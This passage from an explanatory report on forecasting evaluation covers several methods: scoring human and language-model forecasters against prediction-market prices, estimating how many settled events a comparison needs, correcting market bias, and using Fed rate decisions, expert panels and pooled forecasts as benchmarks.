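| Number of traders | At least 20, the size of the smallest accurate markets that Wolfers and Zitzewitz documented | Guessed |
| Horizon, no interest on positions | About 90 days, to keep the effect of waiting under 1 cent | Derived, assuming traders can earn 4% elsewhere |
| Horizon and calibration | No horizon known to be short enough, since Le found political prices on Kalshi too close to 50% even in the last day | Measured |
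| Interest | Within half a percentage point of what traders can earn elsewhere, which extends the 90 days to about two years | Derived, but traders' other returns are guessed |
| Settled contracts | About 165 independent outcomes to detect a 10-point error at a price of 70%, or 660 for a 5-point error | Derived |

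## Scoring other forecasts against a market price

To compare a forecaster with a market, an analyst records both probabilities for the same event at the same moment. Once the outcome is known, the analyst subtracts the forecaster's squared error from the market's. The average of these differences over many events is the forecaster's advantage in Brier score.

Even a small gap in timing can distort the result. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with people, gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that this older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 over 3,175 settled questions, against 0.0767 for the price on the due date. Someone who copied the older price would score 0.0076 worse than the market purely because of the delay.

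### How many events a comparison needs

Let p be the true probability of an event, m the market price and q the forecast. The expected squared error of any forecast is p(1 − p), which nobody can avoid, plus its squared distance from p. The unavoidable part is the same for both sides and cancels out, so

expected advantage = (m − p)² − (q − p)²

If p is 0.20, m is 0.35 and q is 0.20, the expected advantage is 0.15² − 0, or 0.0225.

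Scores on single events are much noisier than that. The forecaster beats the market by 0.1225 − 0.04 = 0.0825 if the event doesn't happen, and loses by 0.64 − 0.4225 = 0.2175 if it does. So a forecaster who has the probability exactly right still loses one time in five, and each loss cancels more than two wins.

The standard deviation of the difference is 2 × |m − q| × √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.12 here. The expected advantage equals 1.96 standard errors when

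n = (1.96 × 0.12/0.0225)² ≈ 109

As with the calibration tests, 109 independent events give only about an even chance of detecting the advantage, and an 80% chance takes about 223. The closer the price is to the truth, the more events it takes to show that a perfect forecaster is better:

| Market price, if the true probability is 20% | Expected advantage of a perfect forecaster | Events needed to reach 1.96 standard errors |
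|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0025 | 983 |
| 30% | 0.0100 | 246 |
| 35% | 0.0225 | 109 |
| 40% | 0.0400 | 61 |

Good Judgment's Superforecasters beat Polymarket by 0.024 in Karvetski's comparison, which used 1,756 daily forecasts but covered only 25 central bank meetings. If the results varied from meeting to meeting as much as in the example above, the standard error would also be 0.024.

Trading profit is a poor substitute for this score. Gu and colleagues give an example in which the price is 50%, the true probability is 60% and the forecaster says 90%. The forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, but buying at 50 cents still earns 10 cents per contract on average, because the forecast is on the right side of the price. They also prove that if a trader bets in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, the expected profit is the advantage in score plus a term for the size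 of that gap, minus the cost of moving the market. Someone who disagrees strongly with the market can therefore make money while being less accurate than it is.

### Correcting the price first

A biased price can make a forecaster look better informed than they are. Suppose events priced at 35% happen 20% of the time. A forecaster who knew only that could change every 35% to 20% and improve their average Brier score on those events by 0.0225. In Le's data, a forecaster with no knowledge of politics could have improved on Kalshi's political prices by about 0.024 by perfectly correcting their bias.

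To remove this effect, the analyst can fit the calibration equation to contracts that settled before the test began, use it to correct each new price, and score forecasters against the corrected prices. In the example, the corrected price is 20%, so a forecaster who only corrected the bias no longer has an advantage.

A forecaster who knows more than that keeps part of the lead. Suppose half of the events priced at 35% have a true probability of 10%, the other half have a true probability of 30%, and one forecaster can tell the two groups apart.

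| Scored against | Says 20% every time | Says 10% or 30%, correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original price of 35% | 0.0225 | 0.0325 |
| Corrected price of 20% | 0 | 0.0100 |

More than two-thirds of the better forecaster's lead over the original price came from the market's bias.

A correction borrowed from another subject could make an AI price less accurate. If an analyst applied Le's steepest political slope, 1.83, to an AI price of 70% that was already right, the corrected price would be 82.5%. A forecaster who also said 70% would gain an undeserved advantage of about 0.016 over the corrected price. Until enough AI contracts have settled to estimate a correction, analysts should publish scores against both the original and the corrected prices.

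### Language models against market prices

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) asked ten language models to forecast 150 Kalshi contracts at five points in each contract's life. The models could search the web for material from before the forecast date, but the researchers withheld the market price. They report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A skill score of +0.10 means the model's Brier score was 10% lower than the market's.

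Just after the contracts opened, four of the ten models beat the price, led by Claude Opus 4.5 at +0.167. Just before they closed, the best result was −0.734. Late prices are often close to 0 or 100%, so the market's Brier score is tiny and a small difference looks large as a ratio. The models did best where traders were unsure. Seven beat prices between 40% and 60%, but none beat prices below 10% or above 90%.

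Newer models have done better. Gu and colleagues collected 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. Of five strong entries they list, Gemini 3.1 Pro (by 0.0076), Claude Fable 5 (0.0039) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.0033) beat the price by statistically significant margins, while two versions of GPT-5.5 did worse than the price. Some of the leads may be due to luck, since these five were among the best of a larger group, and more may be due to correcting the market's bias.

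In a live test on Kalshi, Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67, an 80% return. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24%. This is weak evidence of accuracy because much of the return came from a few trades in one month.

ForecastBench shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. Dominus instead compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

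Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, leading the market by 0.0220 and 0.0173. Both leads are smaller than the 0.024 gain from correcting the bias in Kalshi's political prices. ForecastBench uses other platforms, whose prices may be less biased, but the leads would still be worth recalculating against corrected prices.

### FOMC meetings as a control set

Forecasts about AI can take years to settle, and many have no reliable price to compare them with. An analyst could use rate decisions to test the forecasters, by asking the same people or AI systems for probabilities on both upcoming FOMC meetings and AI events. If a forecaster keeps giving 95% to outcomes that have a 70% chance based on futures prices, that is a reason to doubt their AI forecasts too.

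The test can give results before the committee meets. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes scores based on the squared distance between a forecast and a consensus forecast. If the futures price is close to the true probability, this squared distance is a good estimate of the forecaster's error. In the example it is 0.25², or 0.0625. Showing the same fault from outcomes alone would take about 52 meetings, or six and a half years. Forecasts from a few weeks before the meeting are the most useful, because by the day before almost everyone favors the same outcome.

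But anyone can pass this test by looking up the market's odds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times experiment in which an AI system matched the market on Fed decisions from November 2024. According to the system's explanation of its April 2026 forecast, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Withholding the price only partly solves the problem, because news stories quote FedWatch's odds.

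Access to a market price can greatly improve a forecaster's score. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better, always forecasting 50% scores 50. Dominus reports that the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A good score on rate decisions may therefore show only that a forecaster looked up the probabilities on FedWatch, so a bad score is more informative.

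### Does forecasting skill carry over?

The main objection to this control set is that someone good at reading Fed officials' signals may have no special insight into whether Congress will pass its first major AI law.

Studies of people give some support to the idea that forecasting is a general skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes forecasting skill as a stable trait, although its data come from a single geopolitical tournament. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) discusses an earlier study by psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts struggled to forecast questions in their own fields better than people from other fields did. If specialist knowledge adds so little, accuracy on one subject should give some indication of accuracy on another.

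General skill doesn't prevent mistakes that everyone makes, however. Superforecasters and subject experts alike underestimated AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

For AI systems, Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough test, because they include 30 contracts on each of five subjects. The table shows the skill scores of the three best and three worst models on macroeconomics, the subject closest to rate decisions.

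| Model | Macroeconomics | Science and technology | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.379 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.033 | −0.575 | −0.598 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.021 | −0.378 | −0.484 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −0.333 | −0.596 | −0.703 |
| Trinity Large | −0.342 | −0.605 | −0.376 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.601 | −0.719 | −1.020 |

The three worst models on macroeconomics were also the three worst on science and technology. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two subjects is about 0.70, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between macroeconomics and politics is only about 0.37. Trinity Large, for example, was second from last on macroeconomics but the best of the ten on politics. Three models beat the market on macroeconomics, but none did on politics or on science and technology.

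These samples are small, and an older comparison includes a clear exception. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on Metaculus questions. OpenAI's o3-pro had the worst Brier score on economics, 0.282, but the third best on science and technology, 0.201. Screening the models with a control set of economic questions would have excluded one of the better models for technology.

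AI questions may also need different sources from Fed questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that adding web search to a news archive helped most on technology, health and culture, and made little difference on finance and economics. A likely reason is that news outlets cover scheduled economic releases closely, while the best evidence about a model release may be on a company's website. A system that reads only the news could therefore forecast the Fed well but still do badly on AI questions.

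Some milestone questions may be too hard for models that do well elsewhere. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models judging whether scientific advances would happen were right 46% to 52% of the time, depending on the field, which is about as good as guessing.

Rate decisions therefore look useful for screening out weak forecasters, though they also reject a few good ones. They are a poor basis for ranking those who pass. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) offers another quick screen for human forecasters, using reasoning tests that adjust to each person's ability. The test results predicted accuracy in two separate groups of forecasters.

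### Panels, base rates and pooled forecasts

When an AI contract trades too little to provide a benchmark, an analyst can ask a panel of skilled forecasters instead. A panel can answer on any chosen date without tying up money, and the analyst can hide its answers from the people or systems being tested. Metaculus does this with ten professional forecasters, comparing their combined forecasts with those of a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

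| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 57% instead of 70%. By 2026 the gap had almost disappeared, although individual professionals still held six of the top ten places in the summer. With 99 shared questions in the spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a test with that many questions can't reliably distinguish forecasters who differ by a point or two.

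A panel's forecasts also go out of date unless someone pays for new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute was still comparing 2026 AI systems with human forecasts from 2024 and planned a new round for the fall.

Base rates are an easier benchmark to produce. For a bill, an analyst might use the share of similar bills that became law within a year, adjusted for the time left. This is a low standard, but forecasters can still fail to meet it. Tetlock's experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on policy changes and economic indicators. With AI, it is hard to decide which past events are similar enough to count, especially when the pace of progress has changed.

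Pooling forecasts can cancel out individual errors. In Lee and colleagues' study, the best single model fell short of the market by 6.8%, while the average of Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 fell short by 4.1%. Larger pools aren't always better, though. In the summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten. Whoever builds the pool should choose its members by their results on earlier questions and leave out the forecaster being tested, who would otherwise be compared partly with their own forecast.
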